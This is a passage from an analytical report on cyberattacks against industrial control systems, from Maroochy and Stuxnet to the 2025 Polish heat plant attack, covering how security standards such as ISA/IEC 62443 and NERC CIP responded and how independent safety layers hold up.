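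These five cases can't show how common such failures are. Three come from nuclear plants, which report to a regulator that publishes warnings, whereas a small waterworks may restart a stalled pump and tell nobody. Even nuclear reporting was slow, with the NRC issuing its notice on Davis-Besse seven months after the worm struck. According to CBS News, the agency explained that the operator had only recently acknowledged the disruption. The security order of February 2002 had already warned other plants about connections of this kind, but the notice was the NRC's first public acknowledgement that a worm had come in through one. The notice did not require other plants to do anything.

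## What have deliberate attacks on control systems shown?

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. The supervisory system was new, so engineers blamed the installation. They reinstalled all the software, but the settings at the pumping stations kept changing. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, trace the trouble to a man who had supervised the installation for the contractor, resigned, and then failed to get a job with the council.

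An attack can look much like the accidents at Browns Ferry or Bellingham, and staff at several sites mistook one for the other. This makes attacks hard to count. The best-known cases are still useful, because each contradicted something that many owners of control systems believed.

| Case | Physical effect | Time to recovery | Belief it contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | Days for the clean-up, months for the system | The people who build a system can be trusted with it |
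| Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet), 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Some machines still idle in August 2010 | Isolation is enough |
| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | About 225,000 customers lost power; a year later, part of Kyiv did | Up to about six hours; just over an hour | Grid controls are too specialised for outsiders to use |
| Saudi petrochemical plant (Triton), 2017 | Unplanned shutdown | No official figure | Safety systems are out of reach |
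| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | A major fuel pipeline stopped | Five days to restart | An IT incident leaves operations running |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped | A short outage | A private cellular network is closed to outsiders |

### The contractor and the isolated plant

Abrams and Weiss call the Maroochy attacker an insider, though he was never an employee of the organisation he attacked. The council could vet its own staff, but it had no security policy for the control system, and its contract with the installer did not cover security adequately. He had kept or stolen the installer's equipment. Expert witnesses said the intruder knew the system better than the council's own technicians were likely to.

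The attack continued after engineers discovered it. The system had kept no log of commands, so the contractor had to add one in February. According to the timeline in Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), engineers confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults. The big spill came ten days later, when crews running the pumps by hand couldn't keep up. Sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and then ran into a tidal canal. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars and the contractor more than 500,000. Police arrested the man on 23 April, but the system was so disordered by then that faults didn't return to their normal level until October.

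The control systems at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, had no internet connection. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reasoned that somebody must have carried the malicious software in, perhaps an unwitting employee. They found that in late 2009 or early 2010 Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. This was more than a tenth of those installed.

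These centrifuges normally broke at rates of up to 10% a year, so an operator could easily have attributed the losses to a run of bad machines. Albright and colleagues also considered faulty manufacture. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm that the plant used the type of equipment the software was written for. Iran's president did say that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

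The strategic effect was modest. Output of enriched uranium rose in the quarter when the machines were replaced, although it remained far below the designed level. In an update the following February, quoted by the Iran Times, the same institute said the limited damage implied that destroying centrifuges this way was harder than commonly thought. It added that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 machines, so losing 1,000 could still hurt. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), estimated that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

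### Power, safety and fuel

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to a cyberattack. Crews restored supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but two months later the companies were still running with reduced automation. A second attack in December 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for a little over an hour, a shorter outage than in 2015 even though the attackers had prepared more specialised software.

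Many engineers had assumed that intruders could not reach a safety instrumented system because it was separate from the ordinary controls. In 2017, attackers got malicious software, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. That August, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed, which exposed the intrusion. Staff had blamed faulty equipment for an earlier shutdown in June.

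No injuries were reported, and the known physical effect was lost production. The case is still among the most worrying here because an attacker who can disable a safety system without setting it off removes the protection against every later fault, including accidental ones. In the water tank example, the equivalent would be a float switch that looks normal but no longer cuts the power.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline without needing to reach its controls. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, on its office systems. It shut down the pipeline largely for fear that the infection would spread to the control systems. The pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and filling stations in several states ran out of fuel before and after it restarted on 12 May.

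The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) sorts past attacks with physical effects into four groups. In roughly 30%, the attackers impaired the control equipment. In another 30%, the owner shut down as a precaution, and in 30% more, the plant depended on an office system that had failed. The remaining 10% were knock-on effects from a supplier or customer. About 70% of these attacks therefore didn't have to touch a controller at the affected site, so protecting only the controllers leaves most of the problem unaddressed.

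### A stoppage that looked like a contractor's mistake

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, considered the attacks purely destructive. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and security software blocked the attack on the heat plant.

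Assessments of how close Poland came to disaster vary. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid, but its analysis covered only the farms, not what might have happened to people who relied on the heat plant in that weather.

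The clearest physical effect was at the smaller of two Polish heat plants that were attacked. Poland's prime minister mentioned both plants in January (The Hacker News, 2026), but CERT Polska described the smaller one only in August. It heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attack stopped its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 that morning, while the intruders were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

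Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed that one of them had made an error. It reported the stoppage "for informational purposes only", according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, but it needed more than three months to confirm this. Staff had restored the controllers by resetting them and loading backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The Record reports that investigators could retrace the intrusion only because one router happened to run old software that kept its records through a reset.

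The intruders had entered through a private cellular network that the grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. The industry had treated such networks as isolated, but this one let any connected device communicate with any other device, so a weakness at a wind farm exposed an unrelated heat plant. It is the same problem as the water company's forgotten modem, except that the plant's owner didn't control the network. CERT Polska found the arrangement common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises plant operators who can't verify how such a network is secured to trust it no more than the Internet.

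Officials attributed the other December attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. CERT Polska has not named a culprit for this one.

### How many attacks have had physical effects?

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 attacks in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They include an attack if they are highly confident that it was deliberate, became public, and physically affected manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure, including transport. A production delay counts as a physical effect, and an attack confined to office computers qualifies if it delayed physical work.

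This definition is broad, and the 57 attacks that meet it vary widely. One shut Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month, at an estimated cost to the British economy of about 2.5 billion dollars. In another, a container ship ran aground because someone was jamming satellite navigation. Only seven of the attacks hit oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. At a Norwegian dam, political activists opened the floodgates for some hours through controls exposed to the Internet.

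It is harder to say how many of the 57 attacks reached control equipment. About 65% of the public reports gave too little detail to show how the attack disrupted operations, and a breakdown is no longer published. If the older proportion of 30% still held, the number would be about 17 worldwide.

Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, regards the total as very small and largely unchanged since 2022. He also shows that percentages mean little at this scale. The reported doubling of attacks by states and activists was a rise from 7 to 14. State attacks fell from 6 to 3, while activist attacks rose from 1 to 11. Most of the overall decline came from ransomware, which fell from 45 cases in 2024 to 23 in 2025.

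Ginter and colleagues are certain that their total is too low. Victims often disclose only what the law requires, which may be a sentence saying that "operations" were affected, without specifying whether this means the factory or the accounts department. Some reports are in languages or regions the team couldn't cover, and wartime censorship hides others. One member of the team works for Waterfall, which sells the kind of hardware protection the report recommends, and this is a reason to be careful with their forecast that attacks will increase again in 2026 and 2027. It matters less for the count, since they publish every case and open the report with a decline in attacks.

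The Polish attacks show how easily a case can be left out of the count. Ginter and colleagues excluded them as a near miss because power and heat had kept flowing. When they published, nobody had yet described the stopped turbine at the smaller plant. That stoppage seems to meet their definition, so the figure for 2025 should probably be at least 58. If the turbine had stopped on a quiet day in March, investigators might well have continued to blame a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska therefore wants operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is more than European Union rules require.

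The total for 2026 could be much higher, depending on how many of the US water systems attacked in July suffered physical effects.

### The attack that may not have happened

People also make the opposite mistake. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) reported on 8 February 2021 that an unknown person had twice gained remote access to a computer at a small Florida waterworks. It said that during the second intrusion an operator saw the person raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, and immediately lowered it again. According to GCN (2023), the setting had gone from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. The sheriff said the public had never been in danger. Even so, federal agencies issued an advisory, and some experts called the incident possibly the most successful cyberattack on American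 infrastructure so far.

Two years later Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time, told a conference panel that the incident had been a "non-event". He said the FBI had investigated for four months and found no evidence of outside access. Its leading theory was that the employee who reported the change had made it himself by accident. Detectives had learned that the plant's computers allowed remote access for a consultant, and Braithwaite said they assumed somebody had used it.

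The FBI itself told reporters only that it was "not able to confirm" a targeted intrusion, according to Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). That is weaker than finding that none took place, and the sheriff's office said in April 2023 that its case was still open. Braithwaite was also repeating what FBI officials had told him, and a city may prefer user error to a break-in as the explanation. But he volunteered that the plant had many vulnerabilities and that he should have been held responsible, so he doesn't seem to have been protecting himself. User error is the more likely explanation, although nobody has published the evidence that would settle the question.

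For two years, people cited what was probably a mistake as a leading example of an attack. Braithwaite recalled other city managers thanking him because their requests for security money suddenly went through. Some of that money was probably well spent. In both accounts, the plant's software accepted a set point more than a hundred times the normal one, which is dangerous whoever enters it.

Even a criminal trial can leave doubt about individual events. The Maroochy attacker argued that malfunctions or council employees could have caused some of the messages used as evidence against him. In 2002 the appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions but left his two-year sentence in place, according to Queensland Judgments, an archive of court decisions.

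### Why has damage been rare?

One answer is that people have overstated the danger. Tens of thousands of industrial devices have been reachable from the Internet for years, yet there are perhaps a couple of dozen known attacks on control equipment a year. Most of the outages in the table ended within days, and Stuxnet, the best-funded attack, delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months at most. Security companies have an interest in alarming forecasts, and Oldsmar shows how willing officials and journalists can be to believe the worst. Lindsay concluded from a study of Stuxnet that, because such weapons are hard to build, attack is harder and defence more feasible than most people suppose.

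Slayton's account of that difficulty supports a less comforting answer. Breaking into a computer is fairly cheap, but producing a chosen physical effect also takes knowledge of the process it controls. Engineers pass much of this knowledge to one another at work without ever writing it down. The makers of Stuxnet had to learn details such as how Iran managed the pressure in its centrifuges, probably through human spies, and Slayton thinks the operation cost them far more than it cost Iran. The Maroochy attacker had spent about two years installing the system he later attacked. If damage has been rare because few attackers had such knowledge, the low count is weak evidence of how well the equipment would withstand attackers who have it.

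The two answers are partly compatible because they apply to different kinds of attack. Just stopping equipment doesn't seem to require rare skills. Activists interfered with the Norwegian dam, and criminals caused the Colonial shutdown without tampering with the pumps. These attacks can be very expensive, but owners have usually recovered once they could restart the equipment or run it by hand. Lasting physical damage has been much rarer, in good part because few attackers have the expertise to cause it.

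Attackers' motives also matter. Ransomware gangs mostly want money, and wrecking a turbine earns them no more than locking a billing system. Ginter and colleagues argue that governments use the cheapest method that achieves their aim, so past attacks understate what they could do. This is plausible but hard to test, because the record would look the same if governments had no greater capabilities. Slayton herself warns that a determined government may accept the cost when it values the target enough, as both sides did over Iran's programme.

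The public cases are fairly good evidence that causing lasting damage through control systems has been difficult, but they give little reason to expect it to stay that way. Part of the difficulty was the knowledge attackers needed, which could become easier to acquire, including with the help of AI.

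## How did standards respond, and how long did it take?

The investigators of the 2003 blackout called for mandatory reliability rules for grid companies, and Congress created the legal basis for them in 2005. In January 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American interstate grid, approved eight mandatory cybersecurity standards, more than ten years after a presidential commission warned about control systems in the energy industry. Owners in many other industries had only voluntary standards, and some still do.

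### Zones, conduits and security levels

The most general of the voluntary standards is ISA/IEC 62443, a series from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It can apply to a brewery as well as a refinery. *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, lists the owner's first tasks as assessing the risk, dividing the system into zones and conduits, and specifying a target security level.

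A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a path between zones. The water tank's PLC, pump drive and operator's screen could form one zone, and the office network another. The float switch would be a zone of its own, with no conduit. The finance department's data link, the vendor's modem and the on-call operator's laptop connection would each be a conduit, and the owner would have to list all three and consider them together.

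The owner then decides what kind of intruder each zone should withstand.

| Security level | What the zone should withstand | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse | A technician sends a command to the wrong pump |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills | An activist finds an exposed control screen |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack by people who know control systems | A former contractor with inside knowledge, as at Maroochy |
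| 4 | The same, with large resources and strong motivation | A government team like the one behind Stuxnet |

The part of the series on risk assessment (ISA, 2020) lets an owner compare a zone's target security level with the level its equipment can reach. The IEC defines seven groups of requirements, including identifying users, restricting data flow and keeping resources available, so a device can do well in some groups and badly in others. An old PLC might restart reliably after every fault but still accept Modbus commands from anyone. If the owner wants level 2, that PLC falls short on identification, and the owner has to replace it or put a device in front of it that checks who is sending commands.

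The series also divides the work. The owner sets the target and remains responsible for the site until the equipment is scrapped. The supplier has to develop products securely and keep fixing them. The integrator, which assembles the products into a working system, has to meet the owner's target. The maintenance contractor has to wipe any sensitive data when the equipment is scrapped. The Maroochy attack showed what can happen when a contract leaves such duties vague.

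The main weakness is that the owner chooses the target level. Unless a law, an insurer or a customer demands more, a company can choose level 1 for every zone and still comply.

The other widely used reference is NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82. Its first final edition came out in 2011. The current one, by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), replaced an edition of June 2015, so the Ukrainian blackouts, the Triton attack and the Colonial shutdown all happened between two editions. The new edition widened the scope from industrial control systems to OT in general. It also adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to OT systems of low, moderate and high impact. Federal agencies can use the result as their starting list of controls, though private companies can ignore it.

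### Safety engineering started without attackers

Engineers who design safety systems already had standards. IEC 61508, which appeared between 1998 and 2000, covers electronic safety functions in any industry, and IEC 61511 applied the approach to refineries and chemical plants in 2003. Both rate safety systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at safety integrity level 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, at which a system fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands.

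Suppose the tank's ordinary controls let it overfill once every two years, and the float switch fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. The expected rate of floods is then one every 200 years. Adding a second switch that is equally reliable and fails independently reduces the rate to one every 20,000 years.

Multiplying the two switches' failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and a deliberate attack gives them a common cause. Someone who can disable one switch can probably disable the other soon after, and will choose a moment when the tank is filling. Like safety integrity levels, the security levels in ISA/IEC 62443 run from 1 to 4, but they describe attackers rather than failure rates, so one scale can't be converted into the other.

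Safety and security standards converged slowly. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommended an analysis of security threats where a malicious act was reasonably foreseeable. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 required a security risk assessment of the safety system, covering its weaknesses, the events that could exploit them (including honest mistakes), the consequences, and any extra protection needed. A year later, attackers got into the safety controllers of the Saudi petrochemical plant. In this case the requirement came before the first publicly known attack, but a new edition does not by itself change a plant that is already running.

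### What the grid rules make a company do

The mandatory grid standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and FERC approves them or orders changes. NERC succeeded the council that reported on the 2003 blackout. About 1,636 American companies had to comply with the standards as of April 2025.

A company first identifies the computers whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. It groups them into systems and rates each system as high, medium or low impact. The rating determines how much the company must do in areas such as staff training, physical access and software changes. If a control centre runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation within one interconnected grid, for example, its systems rate at least medium.

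FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes how its staff check compliance by requesting documents, interviewing the people who do the work, watching demonstrations, inspecting equipment, and testing samples when there is too much to examine in full. FERC has run such audits every year since fiscal 2016, alongside those of NERC and its regional bodies. Penalties depend on how serious a risk the violation created, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019, NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at a group of companies it did not name.

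Because the other rules depend on the rating, a company that gets its rating wrong can lose most of the protection without breaking any of them. In the 2025 audits, some companies had left small generators out of their totals. FERC's staff had come across companies operating more than 500 such generators, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes.

Auditors found a related problem the next year, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Affiliates and outside firms were controlling several companies' generators from a single point, while each company rated itself low impact. If three companies with 600 megawatts each use the same control room, none reaches the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but an intruder in that room could affect 1,800 megawatts. The shared cellular network involved in the Polish heat plant attack exposed its users in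 much the same way.

### Monitoring inside the perimeter

For years the CIP standards focused on keeping intruders out. They did not require companies to monitor traffic between machines inside the protected network, so an employee or vendor with legitimate access could do harm unobserved. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a rule on such monitoring, and FERC approved the rule in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025).

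CIP-015-1 requires companies to monitor their protected networks, evaluate unusual activity, keep the data about it, and protect that data from deletion. The last two requirements would have helped the investigators of the Polish heat plant attack. The rule covers all high-impact systems, but only those medium-impact systems that outside equipment can reach over a network. FERC estimated that the rule would increase paperwork for about 400 companies.

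NERC's rule required monitoring only inside the perimeter. FERC approved it and immediately ordered NERC to extend it to systems outside the perimeter that control or record access, such as remote login servers and door badge systems, because an intruder who takes over one of these can enter as a trusted user. Industry associations objected that companies were short of money, equipment and skilled staff, and that the extra monitoring would produce so many false alarms that staff would stop paying attention. They asked for a feasibility study first.

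FERC refused the study, noting that two of the three grid incidents in NERC's report for 2024 were attempts on these systems. On false alarms, it said that companies can set their own alert thresholds. This is true, but a threshold high enough to spare staff from false alarms may also let a careful intruder go undetected, so companies still have the hard task of balancing the two.

NERC filed the extended version in June 2026 and FERC approved it on 10 August, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. Neither version requires companies to monitor anything until 1 October 2028, and the last duties begin on 1 October 2031.

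### Measuring the lag

The table measures each response time from an early public sign of the hazard. The "binding rule" column gives approval dates, which usually come well before anyone has to comply.

| Hazard | Early sign | First guidance or partial step | First binding rule aimed at it | Latest revision | Lag, sign to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reaching grid controls | October 1997, presidential commission | August 2003, NERC's temporary voluntary standard | January 2008, first eight CIP standards | March 2026, eleven revised standards | 10 years |
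| Intruders already inside a grid network | December 2015, Ukraine | June 2011, NIST's guide | Mid-2025, CIP-015-1 | August 2026, CIP-015-2 | 9½ years, and almost 13 to the first duty |
| Coordinated attack on many small grid sites | October 2022, NERC's review | December 2024, NERC's draft rule | March 2026, CIP-003-11 | Same | 3½ years |
| Tampering with water controls (US rules) | Early 2000, Maroochy | 2002, duty on larger systems to assess weaknesses | March 2023, security checks in inspections | Withdrawn October 2023 | 23 years, for a rule that lasted seven months |

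The starting points for these lags are debatable. Counting from the 2003 worm at Davis-Besse, the first duty to do internal monitoring would come more than 25 years later. The lag for small sites is short partly because it is counted from a late date. FERC had approved lighter duties for low-impact systems long before NERC reviewed whether those duties were enough.

After FERC ordered the standard that became CIP-015-1, NERC took 17 months to write it, and FERC took about another year to approve it. Companies then got about 39 months before their first duty took effect, more than half of the total time, to buy monitoring equipment, find staff and fit the work into scheduled outages. NERC was also working through a backlog of 82 FERC directives in November 2024.

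Rules can also lag behind ordinary technology. Offices will have used virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several, for over twenty years by the time the CIP standards accommodate it. The existing standards assumed that companies installed their hardware and software on site, as FERC acknowledged when it proposed changing them. NERC asked for revised standards in July 2024, FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

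A regulator can move much faster in a crisis if it already has the power to act. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security in the United States, had relied on voluntary guidelines for a decade. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021, it issued a binding directive that required pipeline companies to report incidents and name a cybersecurity coordinator. A second directive, with technical requirements, followed in July. This speed suggests that the earlier delay had little to do with not knowing what rules to write.

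### Small sites and old equipment

Most grid systems are rated low impact, so their owners have fewer duties. This makes sense for a single site, because losing one small solar farm hardly matters, but less sense when somebody attacks thirty sites at once, as happened in Poland in December 2025. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) addresses this by requiring owners of low-impact systems to verify remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic.

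Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC this was inadequate. Haddad called it a detection-only approach and wanted companies to be required to respond, with regional security centres and support for small utilities. FERC replied that companies must already have a response plan for low-impact systems, and left response deadlines to later guidance. Haddad seems right that detection does little good at a site with nobody to act on it, since a company with three employees may have a plan and still not read a weekend alert until Monday.

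Old equipment creates a different gap, because a rule can't make a controller do something it lacks the memory or software to do. Until now, companies have been able to apply for an exception where a requirement was technically infeasible. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) addressed concerns about a proposed phrase, "per system capability", which would let companies decide for themselves whether their equipment can meet a requirement. This wording allows for the limits of a twenty-year-old PLC, but it also gives the owner less reason to replace it.

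*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) gives the most detailed recent advice on keeping such equipment in use. CISA published it on 29 April with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, including those from inside the network, because its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. Standard Modbus devices, by contrast, carry out commands without checking who sent them.

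CISA and its partners call blanket use of IT-focused methods in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible". An ordinary network scan may knock an old device offline, so owners should mostly monitor traffic passively. Operators need emergency access that security checks cannot block, through special accounts that are short-lived and closely audited. Every change, including to the security policy itself, should go through engineering, safety and operational reviews, with a full backup before and after.

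Where the old device can't check anything, the guide recommends compensating controls around it. Owners can separate the control system from the safety system, use hardware that lets data flow only outwards, and set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC where the equipment supports this. They should also design each zone to keep running without outside networks. A data historian could then read the water tank's level but not change its set point. As a lasting fix, the guide recommends that owners replace worn-out controllers with ones that have logging, secure communication and access management. This will take decades at the usual rate of replacement, and the guide isn't binding outside government.

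### The water rule that lasted seven months

These gaps overlap in American water systems. Many are small and have old equipment, and federal law has mostly required them to assess their own risks. Since 2002, systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to review weaknesses in their automated controls, among other things, but the duty to assess those weaknesses does not include a duty to fix them.

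On 3 March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to add outside checks. States already inspect public water systems every few years through sanitary surveys. An EPA memorandum interpreted existing regulations as requiring states to evaluate OT cybersecurity during these surveys or through an equivalent process. An interpretation is quicker to issue than a new regulation because the agency doesn't have to publish a proposal and consider comments.

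Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged that shortcut in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit on 17 April. They argued that the memorandum was really a new rule, which the EPA had made without the required public notice, as JD Supra reported. Two water industry associations joined the challenge, and the court suspended the memorandum on 12 July. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) rescinded it in October, citing the litigation, so the court never decided whether it was a new rule.

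Among the challengers, Iowa's attorney general objected to the cost and predicted significantly higher water prices in small towns (*Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule*, 2023). After the withdrawal, the American Water Works Association (2023) repeated its call for strong cybersecurity measures but said that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job". This objection is reasonable, because state inspectors know about wells, pumps and chlorine, but few have training in network security.

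Even so, a poor inspection might have been better than none. On a three-year cycle, inspectors would have visited most community water systems at least once before the attacks of July 2026. Even with a one-page checklist, an inspector could have asked whether the controllers were reachable from the internet. Some owners would have answered wrongly because they didn't know about an old modem, but others would have checked before answering.

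### Did compliance displace security?

Security staff often complain that mandatory rules turn their work into paperwork, and that companies try to satisfy the auditor instead of stopping intruders. The grid provides some good evidence for this. The first CIP standards applied only to assets that companies themselves identified as critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29% of generation owners and operators had reported any. Many had apparently kept their compliance costs down by identifying no critical assets. The later impact tiers replaced much of that discretion with fixed criteria, but the recent audits found companies that fell below the thresholds because they had counted their generators separately.

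Paperwork is also a cost. FERC estimates that the new rule for low-impact sites will cost each of 406 small companies about $33,938, of which $14,938 (44%) is for documentation over three years. Some documentation is useful, such as an accurate list of connections, but a small company may have one person to do both the records and the security.

Year after year, FERC's staff have also reported that most procedures met the requirements but security risks remained. Critics can read this as proof that complying with the standards doesn't make a company secure. It is also what one would expect from any minimum standard, which by design leaves some risk to the owner's judgement. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what the same companies would have done with no rules.

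Voluntary measures have a discouraging record. Few operators, for instance, have adopted the secure versions of industrial protocols, partly because an owner pays for all of the protection but suffers only part of the damage. Most of the people who lost power in the 2003 blackout were not customers of the Ohio utility whose failures helped cause it. Advice doesn't change that incentive, but a penalty does. The required measures may or may not stop attacks, but companies that face no requirement have often not adopted them at all.

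The complaint is a persuasive argument about how to write rules but a much weaker one against having any. Pipeline regulators seem to have reached the same conclusion. After companies objected that the 2021 technical requirements were too rigid for OT, the Transportation Security Administration rewrote them in 2022 to require outcomes, such as keeping the pipeline running if the office network fails, and let each company propose how to achieve them. This approach suits a large operator with its own engineers, but it requires inspectors who can judge whether a proposed design is good enough. A town waterworks with two employees would probably find a checklist easier to follow.

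## Which of the older safeguards held up?

There is some weak evidence that the safeguards required by regulation work. According to SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. However, SANS sells security training, and only about 70 of the just over 330 people it surveyed (22%) reported an incident, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. The comparison also doesn't show which safeguards helped.

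The record of each safeguard is more informative.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Where it held | Where it failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety system | A process fault turning into an accident | Hatch, 2008 | Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017, where intruders got into it | Good for equipment faults, thin for attacks |
| Segmentation | Trouble spreading between networks | Davis-Besse's protection functions, 2003 | Davis-Besse's plant network, 2003; smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Many recorded failures, few measured successes |
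| Control of remote access | Outsiders logging in | No well-known case | Poland, 2025 | Indirect |
| Monitoring | Nothing directly, but it shortens incidents | Maroochy, after the contractor added a log | Ohio, 2003, where alarms stopped unnoticed | Mostly from companies that sell it |
| Manual operation | A computer failure turning into a long outage | Ukraine, 2015 | Maroochy, 2000 | Good case histories, weak surveys |

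Case histories make most safeguards look worse than they are, because successes are harder to count than failures. When a firewall blocks an intruder, for example, there is usually nothing to investigate.

### What independence is worth

Engineers protect dangerous processes with several layers, each of which should work even if the others fail. Suppose that the pressure in a chemical vessel starts to rise dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 10. A safety system then shuts the process down, but fails 1 time in 200. These inputs are illustrative, though 1 in 200 is a realistic target for a safety system at integrity level 2. The expected number of accidents is:

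0.1 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 0.00005 a year

That is one accident every 20,000 years. As with the tank's two float switches, the layers must fail independently, both of each other and of whatever started the event. Now suppose that 5% of the starting events also disable both layers. A network fault might upset the controller, freeze the operator's screen and stop the safety system at the same moment. Nothing stands between those events and an accident, so the sum becomes:

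0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/10 × 1/200) ≈ 0.005 a year

This is one accident every 200 years, a hundred times as many as before. Buying a safety system ten times more reliable would barely change the result, because almost all the remaining accidents bypass it. Reducing the 5% to 1% would cut the rate to about one accident every 1,000 years. Both layers fail together by chance in only 1 event out of 2,000, so any common cause more frequent than that will cause most of the accidents.

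The plant's own history is unlikely to reveal the problem. A vessel with this weakness has about an 86% chance of running for 30 years without an event that disables both layers, so engineers have to find common causes by examining the design.

Some of these causes don't appear on a drawing of the process. The controller and the safety system may have separate cabinets and sensors but still share a network, as the two pump drives at Browns Ferry did. One account may give access to both, and one engineering workstation, the computer on which engineers write and load control programs, may hold the software for both. A mistake or an intruder at that workstation can then change both the ordinary controls and the safety system. The float switch on the water tank avoids these problems because it has no network connection, account or program.

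### Safety systems

The evidence that safety systems work is strongest for ordinary equipment faults, because staff can test for them. Suppose a shutdown valve develops a hidden fault about once every 100 years, and staff test it once a year. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for six months, so the valve is out of action 0.5% of the time, which is the 1 in 200 used above. If staff test it only every four years, the figure rises to 1 in 50. An owner who skips tests to avoid stopping production therefore has a less reliable safety system than the design specifies.

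Evidence about attacks comes mainly from the Saudi petrochemical plant, where the fail-safe design worked but the separation of the safety system from other networks didn't. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university teaching notes, records a failed attack and a safe shutdown, which is correct but generous to the safeguards. According to the website OT ICS Monitor, the controllers shut the plant down because the attackers' software had a defect. Without the defect, the attackers would have disabled the protection silently. The same account describes the safety system as isolated by design but still reachable from the engineering workstations' network.

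In a podcast on a clause of the safety standard IEC 61511, the engineering consultancy Kenexis notes that many people who use off-the-shelf PLCs for safety are surprised to learn that they may not leave maintenance and engineering interfaces connected while the process is running. In the podcast's example, complying means driving for an hour through fields with hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, to turn a switch. Leaving the interface connected avoids the drive and exposes the technician to less danger, but it gives up some of the independence on which the calculation depends.

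### Segmentation

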